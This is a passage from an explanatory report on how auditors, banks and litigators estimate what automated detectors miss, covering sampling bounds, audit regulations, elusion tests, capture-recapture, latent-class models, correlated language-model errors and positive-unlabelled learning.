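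If 59 entries sampled from the unopened part are all clean, the error rate there is below 5%, but 5% of 999,500 is still almost 50,000 entries. With 2,995 clean entries, the limit falls to about 1,000 misstated entries. Limiting the error rate to a given percentage therefore takes as much work as it would without the model. The model helps by finding 60 misstatements that the company can correct.

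The random sample would also be unlikely to reveal any of the 40 that remain, since even 2,995 entries would have only about an 11% chance of including one. The sample can rule out that the model is overlooking misstatements on a large scale, but not that it has overlooked a handful. Auditors can also use such samples to estimate a model's recall, though with so few true cases the estimate would be very uncertain.

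When the limit is in dollars, combining the methods lowers it. In the example with $200 million of invoices, suppose the auditor opens all the largest invoices and the highest-ranked of the others, which together account for $120 million. The auditor then picks 59 random dollars from the remaining $80 million. If the invoices behind them are all correct, any overstatement in that part is below $4 million, compared with the $10 million limit from a sample of the whole balance. The model helps lower the limit only by directing the auditor to invoices that would otherwise have been left in the remainder. Opening large invoices reduces the remainder fastest, whether or not they look suspicious.

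### Entries missing from the file

Neither the model nor the sample can reveal an entry missing from the file the company gave the auditor, just as UBS's software could not check wires it never received. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools. It reports that the firms make each audit team responsible for checking that the data it puts into a tool is complete and accurate, but that some of their approval forms did not explicitly mention this duty.

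Automated compliance certification can have the same weakness. Many software companies need a report such as SOC 2, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls, such as those over data security. Some use a platform that connects to their systems and collects evidence for the accountant. The platform may check every laptop and user account it has on record, but an accountant who works only from those records will not learn about a server that nobody connected.

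### What audit firms know about their tools

All six firms in the FRC's review (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) had a process for certifying tools, which means testing and approving them before auditors use them. The firms checked that each tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with what they expected or by reviewing its code. This is a sensible test for software that adds up a column or matches invoices to payments, since someone can work out the right answer in advance. For a model that ranks entries by risk, the test can confirm that the software calculates scores correctly, but it doesn't measure how many real misstatements receive low scores.

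The firms' monitoring of tools in use did not fill that gap. They generally tracked only the more popular tools, mainly to count how many audit teams used them, often for licensing. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. One firm compared usage with targets, but a tool that misses most misstatements can still be popular, especially if it saves time. The FRC noted that a tool's use may sometimes come up when a firm investigates the causes of a problem. Such an investigation starts only after somebody has noticed the problem, so, like a bank's count of subpoenas, it is biased toward misses that have already been noticed.

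Other findings also bear on silent failures:

- Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on its certification form. The others said that they passed such information on through training and guidance where relevant.
- Most firms certified a tool again only after someone changed or updated it, and they usually relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice that this was necessary. One firm required a new certification at least every three years.
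- Some older tools had never gone through the formal process, although the firms explained that they had tested them when they were introduced.

Retesting a machine learning model only when its software changes is a questionable policy, because the model's ranking of entries may get worse even if the model stays the same. The audited company may buy a subsidiary, start selling subscriptions or adopt new accounting software, and entries that were once unusual then become routine.

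The review describes the firms' practices in 2024, when they answered the FRC's questions, and these may have changed since. The firms were already using machine learning on full sets of journal entries and revenue transactions, but they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other productivity tools. They acknowledged that their certification processes might not address the added risks of AI and were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible.

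Accountancy Age reports that Deloitte uses AI to review board minutes and analyse complex contracts. A miss could be a contract clause that the software leaves out of its analysis. As with the AI investigators' omissions, finding it would require checking the source, here by reading a sample of the original contracts.

According to the SEC's notice, US inspectors from the PCAOB found that some auditors who used data analysis did not properly evaluate the reliability of the company's information or certain items their procedures had flagged. Auditors can therefore fail to investigate an unusual entry properly even when it is at the top of the list. The notice does not give a rate for these failures, and it covers conventional software as well as AI.

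### What the audit rules require

In June 2024, the PCAOB adopted amendments to its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and on responding to the risk of misstatement (AS 2301). The amendments concern "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. The Board chose not to address artificial intelligence specifically, but the requirements apply to any audit under its standards, whatever software the auditor uses.

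If an auditor identifies items for further investigation while testing individual transactions, the amended AS 2301 requires the auditor to determine whether those items indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. The Board did not prescribe how to investigate. An auditor may sometimes group similar items, for instance when exchange rate changes explain hundreds of small differences between invoices and payments.

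A separate paragraph requires an auditor who tests specific items to determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement, alone or in combination. If there is, the auditor must carry out further tests that address that risk. Opening the 500 highest-ranked entries looks like a selection of specific items, so the auditor would have to consider the other 999,500. But the paragraph doesn't require a random sample or set a numerical limit, and an auditor might decide from knowledge of the business that the risk in the remainder is low.

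During the consultation, some commenters asked the Board whether an analysis of an entire population that flags nothing is sufficient evidence by itself. The Board declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary too much, but it offered an example. An auditor who has matched all invoiced quantities to shipped quantities in the company's own records may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and records of cash received. The example suggests that the Board does not regard full coverage as sufficient in every case, though it leaves the decision to the auditor.

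The amendments also address data that a company received from outside and gave to the auditor electronically, since the company could have altered it. The auditor must understand where the data came from and how the company processed it, and must test either the company's procedures for handling the data or its controls over them. These steps reduce the risk of analysing a corrupted file, but they do not measure what a model misses when the file is intact.

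The PCAOB says these requirements apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company that uses the calendar year, the first audit under them covers 2026 and will normally finish in early 2027, so inspectors have had little chance to see how auditors apply them to ranked ledgers.

A wider PCAOB standard, QC 1000, covers how an audit firm controls the quality of its work, including its responsibilities for technology. It takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). The choice of standard matters because an audit team can judge whether a tool's results make sense for one company, but only the firm can compare the tool's performance across hundreds of audits.

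The American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body, published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, explains that the aid covers AI in both companies' financial reporting and auditors' own work. The aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, including in parts of the business that affect the accounts only indirectly. If a company's model misclassifies thousands of transactions in the same way, an auditor's model that searches for unusual entries may treat them as normal.

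In the UK, the FRC's *AI in Audit* (2025) concentrates on what auditors must document. An audit team that uses an AI tool to assess risks or gather evidence must record its use in that audit's file, but the firm can keep some information about how the tool was developed and works centrally. The FRC also expects tools to be suitably explainable, so that people can understand how they reached their results. An explanation of why the model ranked an entry highly helps the auditor who checks that entry, but the auditor would also need evidence of how often the model is wrong to judge the entries nobody checks. The FRC's review only encourages firms to develop measures of a tool's effect on audit quality.

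## Estimating misses by sampling what was not flagged

A bank can estimate its misses much as an auditor limits the errors in unopened entries, by reviewing a random sample of what its system did not flag. The invented bank caught 1,000 customers and left 980,000 unflagged. If investigators review n of those 980,000, chosen at random, and find r whom the bank should have reported, then

Estimated misses = 980,000 × r / n

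Estimated recall = caught / (caught + estimated misses).

Suppose the bank reviews 3,000 unflagged customers and finds three misses. That is one in a thousand, so the bank estimates 980 misses among its 980,000 unflagged customers and a recall of 1,000 / 1,980, or 51%. The calculation needs no assumptions about how launderers behave or how the software works, so it applies equally to fixed rules, machine learning and language models. Its weakness is that launderers are rare, so the estimate depends on a handful of cases.

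### The rule of three

If the 3,000 reviews find no misses, the formula gives a recall of 100%, which the evidence cannot support. The auditor's formula for clean samples gives a more cautious answer. At 95% confidence, the limit on the miss rate p comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 3,000 allows a miss rate of up to 0.1%, or 980 of the 980,000 customers, so recall could be as low as 51%. Finding even one miss makes the result much worse:

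| Misses found in 3,000 reviews | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall | Lowest recall at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 327 | 75% | 39% |
| 2 | 653 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 980 | 51% | 28% |

To support a claim of 90% recall, the bank would have to show that it missed no more than 111 customers, a rate of about 0.011%. It would need to review about 26,500 unflagged customers without finding a miss. At half an hour each, these reviews would take longer than reviewing all 20,000 of the year's alerts. Even if the bank's true recall were 95%, a sample of that size would contain at least one miss about three times in four, and so fail to support the claim.

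Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that reporting a single estimate without a range rewards people for checking less. If the invented bank had missed 980 customers, a sample of 3,000 would include none of them only 5% of the time, but a sample of 300 would include none 74% of the time. A manager who wanted to report 100% recall would choose the smaller sample.

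Recall estimates from small samples also tend to be too high. Webber, who studied document searches, gives an example in which true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 retrieved documents and 100 unretrieved ones produce an average estimate of 31%. To produce a range, Webber recommends using the samples to work out plausible numbers of relevant documents among the retrieved and unretrieved documents. A computer then draws many pairs of these numbers, calculates recall for each pair and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

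### Below-the-line testing

Few banks could manage 26,500 extra reviews. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026) calls simple random sampling "often impractical" for models that raise alerts themselves. It suggests below-the-line testing instead, because misses are more likely just under the threshold. For a fixed rule, the bank lowers the threshold and analysts review the extra alerts, according to Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*.

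This is a sensible way to check a threshold, but it gives little information about cases far below it. Suppose 20,000 of the invented bank's unflagged customers scored near the threshold and the other 960,000 scored far below it. Investigators sample the 20,000 and find that 1% of the sample are misses, which implies about 200 in that group. If the bank assumes there are none elsewhere, it will estimate its recall at 1,000 / 1,200, or 83%. If it then reviews a sample of 3,000 from the 960,000 and finds no misses, the rule of three implies that group could still contain up to 960, so recall could be as low as about 46%.

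Sampling only the cases just below a threshold can lead to a threshold that is too high. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, shows this using 10,000 artificial transaction totals and 20 possible thresholds. The goal was to find the highest threshold at which suspicious cases made up no more than 20% of everything below it. In one test, the share of suspicious cases rose and fell as the amounts increased, and the correct threshold was usually level 3. Two search methods that sampled only the band just below each threshold typically chose one about 14 levels too high, because they had reached a band with few suspicious cases. When the same methods sampled everything below the threshold, their median error was zero.

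Vis also looked for ways to reduce the number of reviews. One method moved up or down one level at a time. Another, bisection, tested the middle level and then the middle of whichever half remained. The table shows the median number of reviews each method needed, and how much bisection could lower its median by reusing earlier reviews that also applied to the next threshold.

| Test | One level at a time | Bisection | Bisection with reused reviews |
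|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious share rises and falls | 698 | 973 | 507 |
| Suspicious share rises with the amount | 2,376 | 1,263 | 378 |
| Suspicious share is constant | 1,848 | 1,056 | 315 |

These savings depend on the generous 20% limit. If 20% of the invented bank's unflagged customers were launderers, the bank would be missing 196,000 launderers. Limiting the miss rate among unflagged cases also does not guarantee good recall. In the test with a constant share, about 13% of the totals were suspicious whatever the amount, so even the highest threshold met the limit, although it caught almost none of the suspicious totals. When Vis instead required the system to catch 80% of the suspicious totals, the lowest threshold was the correct one.

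The Dutch Banking Association suggests estimating recall by extrapolating from alerts and borderline cases to the remaining cases, but acknowledges that this requires statistical assumptions and further work on the method. The main assumption is that misses become steadily rarer as scores fall. This is plausible for launderers who narrowly avoided an alert, but may be badly wrong for those whose methods the model never learned to recognise, because their scores could be anywhere.

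van de Pol (2023), in *Laundromats*, tested a related shortcut on synthetic transactions, training classifiers on past alerts to estimate how much a rule-based system missed. The true miss rates ranged from 73% to 99%, while the classifiers' estimates ranged from 16% to 65%. A bank that relied on those estimates would have thought its monitoring far better than it was.

### Stratified sampling

A bank can review more cases near the threshold without ignoring the others by using stratified sampling. It divides the unflagged population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If group s contains N_s customers and investigators find r_s misses in a sample of n_s, then

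Estimated misses = sum over all groups of N_s × r_s / n_s.

The weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. If the invented bank reviews 1,500 of the 20,000 customers near the threshold and 1,500 of the 960,000 far below it, each miss it finds near the threshold represents about 13 customers, and each one far below represents 640. Dividing the unweighted number of misses by 3,000 would greatly exaggerate the overall miss rate.

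The value of this plan depends on where the misses are. The next table assumes 200 misses near the threshold and compares two possibilities for the rest. The typical error is one standard deviation of the estimated number of misses.

| Misses far below the threshold | Typical error, 3,000 random reviews | Typical error, 1,500 reviews in each group | Random reviews needed to match the stratified plan |
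|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 262 | 95 | about 23,000 |
| 96 | 311 | 253 | about 4,500 |

If nearly all the misses score near the threshold, a stratified sample estimates their number as precisely as a random sample more than seven times as large. If a third of the misses score far below it, most of that advantage disappears. The bank cannot easily tell which is true, because 1,500 reviews far below the threshold would probably find no misses in either case.

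The stratified plan also gives a weaker guarantee about the larger group. Finding no misses in a sample of 1,500 from that group still allows up to 1,920 misses there, whereas finding none in 3,000 reviews spread over all the unflagged customers allows only 980 in total. A bank therefore has to choose between the best estimate under its assumptions about the scores and the tightest upper limit that holds even if those assumptions are wrong.

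### Letting a model choose what to review

Importance sampling takes the same idea further by giving each customer an individual chance of selection. Let q_i be the chance that any one draw picks customer i, and let y_i be 1 if that customer turns out to be a miss and 0 otherwise. After n independent draws,

Estimated misses = (1/n) × sum over the draws of y_i / q_i.

A customer who is twice as likely to be picked counts half as much in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the model that sets the chances is poor, provided every possible miss has some chance of being picked. It is most precise when each customer's chance of being picked, q_i, is proportional to the square root of the probability that the customer is a miss. For example, a customer who is 100 times as likely to be a miss should be ten times as likely to be picked.

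In practice nobody knows those probabilities, so a model has to estimate them. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020), a paper on problems where there may be one true case in a million, offers a way to improve the estimates during the review by using each batch of answers to update the chances of selection for later cases. The paper proves that the performance estimate approaches the true value as reviews accumulate, and that the estimate's error eventually follows a bell curve, so the user can calculate a margin of error. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses a classifier's own scores to choose cases when the category is rare and there is money to label only a few. It notes that some competing methods rely on assumptions that hold only after people have labelled hundreds of cases.

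A poor model can make the estimate vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose the invented bank's model assigns only 300 of 3,000 draws to the 960,000 customers far below the threshold. Each miss found there would count as 3,200. With 200 misses estimated near the threshold, finding just one far below it would cut estimated recall from 83% to 23%. Most such samples would contain no misses from far below the threshold, and their recall estimates would be too high.

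Using a model to choose which unflagged customers to review saves effort when the model ranks missed launderers above other unflagged customers. The detection model has already failed to do this for the launderers it scored lowest, so a sample based on its scores may miss them too. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing the sample with different information, such as police inquiries or newly reported laundering methods, and by always reserving a substantial share of reviews for customers picked at random.

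### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must give the other side every relevant document from a collection of perhaps millions. They search by keyword or use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. To estimate what they missed, they review a random sample of the discarded documents. They call this an elusion test, and the share of discarded documents that are relevant is the elusion rate.

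According to Practical Law (2016), *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first US federal opinion to approve technology-assisted review. Grossman and Cormack report that courts in Ireland, the UK and Australia have also approved it, but that people still disagree about what counts as a reasonable process.

In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 patent dispute, one company used an elusion test to check keyword searches rather than machine learning. According to the law firm Sidley, the company reviewed 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, which implied about 530 in a discard pile of roughly 660,000. The other side then asked for a targeted search of the pile, which found 28 more. A further search found another 18, and the special master, an official appointed to handle the dispute, ordered the company to hand them over.

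The special master described elusion testing as "a standard quality assurance practice" that can help show that a party made a reasonable inquiry. But he doubted this result, partly because the sample contained none of the 28 documents. That was weak evidence against the sample, since a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. The sample result was also consistent with anywhere from about 70 to 2,000 relevant documents in the pile, so finding another 28 was unsurprising. The searches showed that many relevant documents can remain even when the elusion rate is low, and that a targeted search can retrieve some of them with little effort.

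An elusion test usually estimates recall more precisely in legal document review than at a bank, because relevant documents are less rare than launderers. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes a test that finds three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The elusion rate is then probably between 0.06% and 0.81%, or 60 to 810 missed documents, and recall is between 83% and 99%. At the invented bank, the same elusion rates would mean roughly 590 to 7,900 missed customers and recall between 11% and 63%.

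### What reviewer mistakes do to the estimate

The ACEDS example assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. At a bank, even a small rate of mistakes can ruin the estimate. If a share p of the unflagged customers are misses, reviewers recognise a share s of those, and they wrongly suspect a share f of the innocent ones, then the share they report as misses will average

s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the invented bank missed 980 customers, so that its true recall is 51%, and it reviews 3,000 unflagged customers. The table shows the average results:

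| Reviewers' mistakes | "Misses" found | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 980 | 51% |
| Overlook 30% of true cases | 2.1 | 686 | 59% |
| Also suspect 1 innocent customer in 1,000 | 5.1 | 1,665 | 38% |
| Also suspect 1 innocent customer in 200 instead | 17.1 | 5,581 | 15% |

Overlooking launderers in the sample raises estimated recall. Wrongly suspecting innocent customers lowers it, and this error has the larger effect here because there are 999 innocent customers for every launderer. In the last row, about 15 of the 17 people reported as misses are innocent.

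If the bank knew both error rates, it could correct the estimate by solving for p:

p = (share reported − f) / (s − f).

But it would need to know f very precisely. With the figures in the last row, assuming f is 0.4% instead of 0.5% gives about 2,390 misses instead of 980, and assuming 0.6% gives a negative number.

A second, careful review of the 17 apparent misses would be more useful, and at half an hour each it would take less than nine hours. Finding the launderers whom reviewers overlooked takes far longer, because they are among the nearly 3,000 customers the reviewers cleared. If reviewers recognise only 70% of true cases, a sample of 3,000 in which they find none is consistent with up to 1,400 misses instead of 980, and recall could be as low as 42%.

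Reviewers may do worse on these samples than on ordinary alerts. The Dutch Banking Association says that analysts often give sampled cases a faster or simpler review, for example without contacting the customer, and warns that the results are not equivalent to those of a full investigation. Deloitte warns that wanting to keep costs down could influence how analysts judge the extra cases, because finding many misses would mean a lower threshold and more alerts to review. In addition, almost every sampled customer is innocent, and people tend to overlook rare cases.

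Mistakes in the original alert reviews also affect the result. If 1% of the 19,000 closed alerts were for actual launderers, the bank missed another 190, and its recall would be 46% instead of 51%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the discarded documents can overstate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. A bank can do the same with its reports and its closed alerts.

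Some alerts may never have been reviewed. According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank found that its wire transfers from June 2013 had raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and that it had reviewed fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity. Unreviewed alerts need their own sample because they were flagged, but nobody checked whether they were false alarms.

### What no sample can find

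A sample can include only transactions from the records it is drawn from. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank let non-customers send cash through a large money transmitter at its branches but did not put these transfers through its monitoring system. The below-the-line tests that the bank ran until 2012 could not have found them, however many cases its staff reviewed. A later six-month look-back found that the bank had not detected or reported more than $12 million in suspicious transactions involving the transmitter. To find gaps like this, a bank has to draw the sample from its original payment records for every product it offers.

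A sample also cannot reveal crimes that look ordinary in one bank's records. If the evidence against the furniture importer is in the supplier's account at another bank, every competent investigator who reviewed the importer's account would clear it, so a larger sample would not help. Sampling therefore estimates the bank's detection rate only for cases that its own investigators would recognise as suspicious. Its detection rate for all the laundering that passes through its accounts could be much lower.

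## Estimating misses from a second detector or a statistical model

Sampling unflagged customers takes thousands of reviews to find a few misses. A bank can instead compare its list of launderers with someone else's, or use a statistical model to estimate how many it missed. These methods need fewer reviews, and sometimes none, but they rely on assumptions that the bank usually cannot check.

### Capture-recapture

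To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about 60% of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, works for any two overlapping lists of cases.

The invented bank has reported 1,000 customers. Suppose that police inquiries and other banks name 200 suspicious customers, of whom 120 are among the 1,000. Then

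Estimated recall = 120 / 200 = 60%

Estimated total = 1,000 × 200 / 120 = 1,667.

The bank therefore missed about 667 launderers. The outside sources have named 80 of them, which leaves about 587 whom nobody has found.

With sampling error alone, the bank's recall would be between about 53% and 67%. This range is much narrower than the bank could get from reviewing 3,000 unflagged customers, and it costs almost nothing to obtain. But it is valid only if the outside sources were as likely to name a launderer the bank had missed as one it had reported.

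That is doubtful, because crude launderers are easier for everyone to catch. The next table splits the same lists into crude and careful launderers.

| | Crude | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launderers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Reported by the bank | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Named by outside sources | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| On both lists | 112 | 8 | 120 |

The bank sees only the last three totals, so it still estimates its recall at 60%. Its true recall is 40%, and it has missed 1,500 launderers, not the estimated 667. It could get the right answer by applying the formula to each group separately, but it would have to know how careful each customer was, and its estimate for the careful group would depend on eight people.

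Recall also looks too high if the bank counts customers it reported only because the police had asked about them. If 30 of the 120 were reported for that reason, the bank's own system found 90 of the 200, or 45%. Recall can look too low if the police concentrate on crimes that the bank's rules don't cover, or if the bank fails to match a customer whose name the police spelled differently.

These failures may not be visible in the result. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) applied capture-recapture to three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. The true number was known, so Theodoro could check how often the 95% range contained it. When log entries disappeared independently at random, the range contained the true number about 95% of the time. When entries were a fifth more likely to disappear for actions that one log could not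 record, it did so only 19% of the time, although the range was barely wider. In one setting, matching records by what they described instead of by an exact identifier also reduced how often the range contained the true number, from about 95% to 40%.

With a third list, statisticians can estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. They still have to make an assumption about how all three interact, and they cannot test it with the data.

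No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate a bank's recall for money laundering. The closest is probably *Known unknowns*, in which Ashton, Burnett and colleagues (2021) studied 1,869 enforcement notices that UK financial regulators issued between 2002 and 2015. They treated each year as a separate sample and measured how often the regulators caught the same firm or person again. They concluded that the regulators detected at most 10% of offences before 2011 and at most 25% afterwards.

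Ashton and colleagues describe these figures as upper limits because offenders who have never been caught are probably harder to catch. However, a firm that stayed in business and broke no rules would look like one that had escaped detection, which pushes the estimates down. The results also depend heavily on the model. The estimates fell to 3.6% and 7.5% when the researchers assumed that being caught did not affect a firm's chance of being caught again the next year. Only 1.3% of the cases involved money laundering, and the study measured how well regulators catch firms rather than how well banks catch customers.

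Governments have better lists of criminal targets than banks do. In *Money laundering and the harm from organised crime* (2024), the Australian Institute of Criminology linked suspicious matter reports from 2014 to 2021 to people on a national list of such targets. This kind of matching could show what share of known targets the country's banks had reported, although police may have added some people to the list because of those reports.

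The bias towards crude cases matters less if the second source finds nearly everything. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used a case close to this, the extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients after the audit firm collapsed. If fraud was equally common at other companies, any difference in the amount discovered shows how much normally stays hidden. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The share ranged from 29% to 52% depending on how they defined fraud, and it would be lower if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds.

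### Latent-class models

Capture-recapture needs two lists of true cases, but a latent-class model can work with detectors that also raise false alarms. It uses several detectors' yes-or-no results for the same customers to infer both the true answer for each customer and each detector's error rates.

Whether misses can be estimated this way depends partly on the number of unknowns. Two detectors can agree on yes, agree on no, or disagree in two ways. Since the four shares add up to 100%, they provide only three independent facts. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each detector's recall and false-alarm rate. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that adding a second group of people with a different prevalence can solve the problem, provided the detectors' error rates are the same in both groups, because there are then six facts and six unknowns. Adding a third detector instead of a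 second group gives seven facts and seven unknowns.

Dawid and Skene published a method for larger panels in 1979. It starts with a rough guess at each true answer, such as the majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate each detector's error rates. It then gives more weight to detectors that seem reliable, updates the guesses and repeats until the results stop changing.

Both methods assume that the detectors' errors are independent for cases with the same true answer. Among launderers, for example, one detector missing a customer must not make another detector more likely to miss that customer. If all the detectors miss the same launderers, the model receives only "innocent" results for those customers.

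The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a related method to estimate the tax evasion its examiners miss in the returns they audit. The method builds on work by the economist Feinstein, who modelled how detection rates differ between examiners. If some examiners find twice as much unreported income as others on similar returns, the gap suggests how much the others missed.

According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, this correction raised the estimate of tax lost to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. That implies the examiners found only about 52% of the underreported tax. The IRS had not analysed why they missed the rest, and it gave no standard errors for its projections in a 2023 release on the tax gap. GAO reports that by July 2025 the IRS was developing a new method.

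Comparing examiners cannot reveal evasion that all of them miss. US random audits have missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and pass-through businesses, so even the corrected figure may be too low.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A bank could easily assemble a panel of detectors by asking several language models to review the same customers. The estimate would then depend on how often the models miss the same launderers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, and the same algebra applies to misses. If the models miss shares a and b of the true cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

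Share both miss = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

Suppose there are 1,000 launderers and each of two models misses 200. If their misses are independent, both models miss the same 40 launderers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the number missed by both rises to 104.

The bank sees that each model caught 800 launderers and that 704 appear on both lists. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 800 × 800 / 704, or about 909. The two models together have found 896, so the bank concludes that about 13 remain, when the true number is 104. It also estimates each model's recall at 88% instead of the true 80%.

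A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, at least for other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k models with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is roughly

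k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

For Kohli's panel, this is about 2.2. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a customer is suspicious.

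Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different families.

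Better models may not solve the problem either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

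A more elaborate latent-class model can allow for correlation between each pair of detectors, but this may not be enough. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths questions. All 67 models failed on the same 17 questions (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The exact gap is uncertain because 17 questions is a small sample. If laundering cases follow a similar pattern, some will get past every model a bank could choose, and the bank will not be able to tell how many from the pairwise correlations.

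Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method on the panel's answers. In the main test, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. At a bank, shared errors could also lead the method to underestimate a good detector's accuracy. If two language models miss the same launderers and a human investigator catches them, the method may accept the models' answers and count the investigator's correct ones as false alarms.

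Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. A bank could ask each model, in separate questions, whether a customer's payments fit the customer's business and whether they don't. This would give only a minimum count of shared errors, because models that consistently give the same wrong answer pass the check.

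None of these experiments tested money-laundering alerts. Until someone measures shared errors on real alerts, a bank has no good reason to assume that its models make independent errors.

### Learning from known and unknown cases

Positive-unlabelled learning uses only one list of known cases. If a bank has reported a customer, the method treats that customer as a launderer. It treats everyone else as unknown rather than innocent.

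Elkan and Noto set out the basic method in 2008. As *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which applies such methods to illicit massage businesses, explains, they showed that a model trained on known and unknown cases can recover the true probabilities if the known cases are a random draw from all true cases. Let g(x) be the model's estimate of the probability that a customer with characteristics x is on the bank's list, and let c be the share of all launderers on the list. Then

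Probability that the customer is a launderer = g(x) / c.

The bank can estimate c, the share of launderers it has reported, by setting aside some reported customers, training the model without them and averaging the scores it gives them. This works because the score is the probability that a customer has been reported, which is c for someone who is certainly a launderer. If the average score is 0.4, the bank has reported 40% of its launderers, so its 1,000 reported customers imply a total of 2,500. A customer who scores 0.1 has a 25% chance (0.1 / 0.4) of being a launderer.

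Since c is also the bank's recall, this method can measure misses without reviewing anyone, but only if the list is a random draw of launderers. A list that comes from alerts is not random, because it contains the kinds of launderers that the bank's system was built to find.

The earlier bank's rules caught 400 of its 500 cash launderers and none of the 500 who disguised the money as payment for goods. A model trained on the list of caught customers learns to recognise cash launderers and gives them an average score of 0.8, because four in five are on the list. The bank concludes that its recall is 80%, when it is 40%. Launderers who use trade get scores near zero because nobody like them is on the list.

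If launderers look much like innocent customers, the model gives low scores even to known launderers. The estimate of c is then too low, and the bank appears to miss more than it does. This error runs opposite to the previous one and could partly cancel it, but the bank would have no way to tell whether it did.

These errors matter less if a bank only wants to decide whom to investigate first, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021) makes a similar point. It classified about 54% of the single-bidder auctions it examined as suspicious, relying on the assumption of random labels, which it calls "a rather strong one".

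Recent work on money laundering also uses positive-unlabelled learning mainly to find launderers, not to count the missed ones. *Clue-Guided Money Laundering Group Discovery* (2026) starts from a few confirmed accounts and treats surrounding accounts as unknown until analysts clear some of them. *MINT* (2026) trains its model as if each unverified account were partly illicit, in proportion to an assumed share of illicit accounts. A bank cannot use this method to measure its recall, because the assumed share already implies a value for it.

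National estimates of money laundering are too vague to be used to calculate the share of cases that compliance checks miss. In *Measuring the Scale of UK Money Laundering* (2026), the Joffe Trust, a UK charity, calls the National Crime Agency's figure of "hundreds of billions" too broad. It also cites a review that found every approach to measuring illicit money "fraught with error".

### Correcting a model with a few human reviews

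Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap judgements from a model with a few careful ones from people. The model judges every case, and people review a random sample to measure how far off the model is. For a yes-or-no question,

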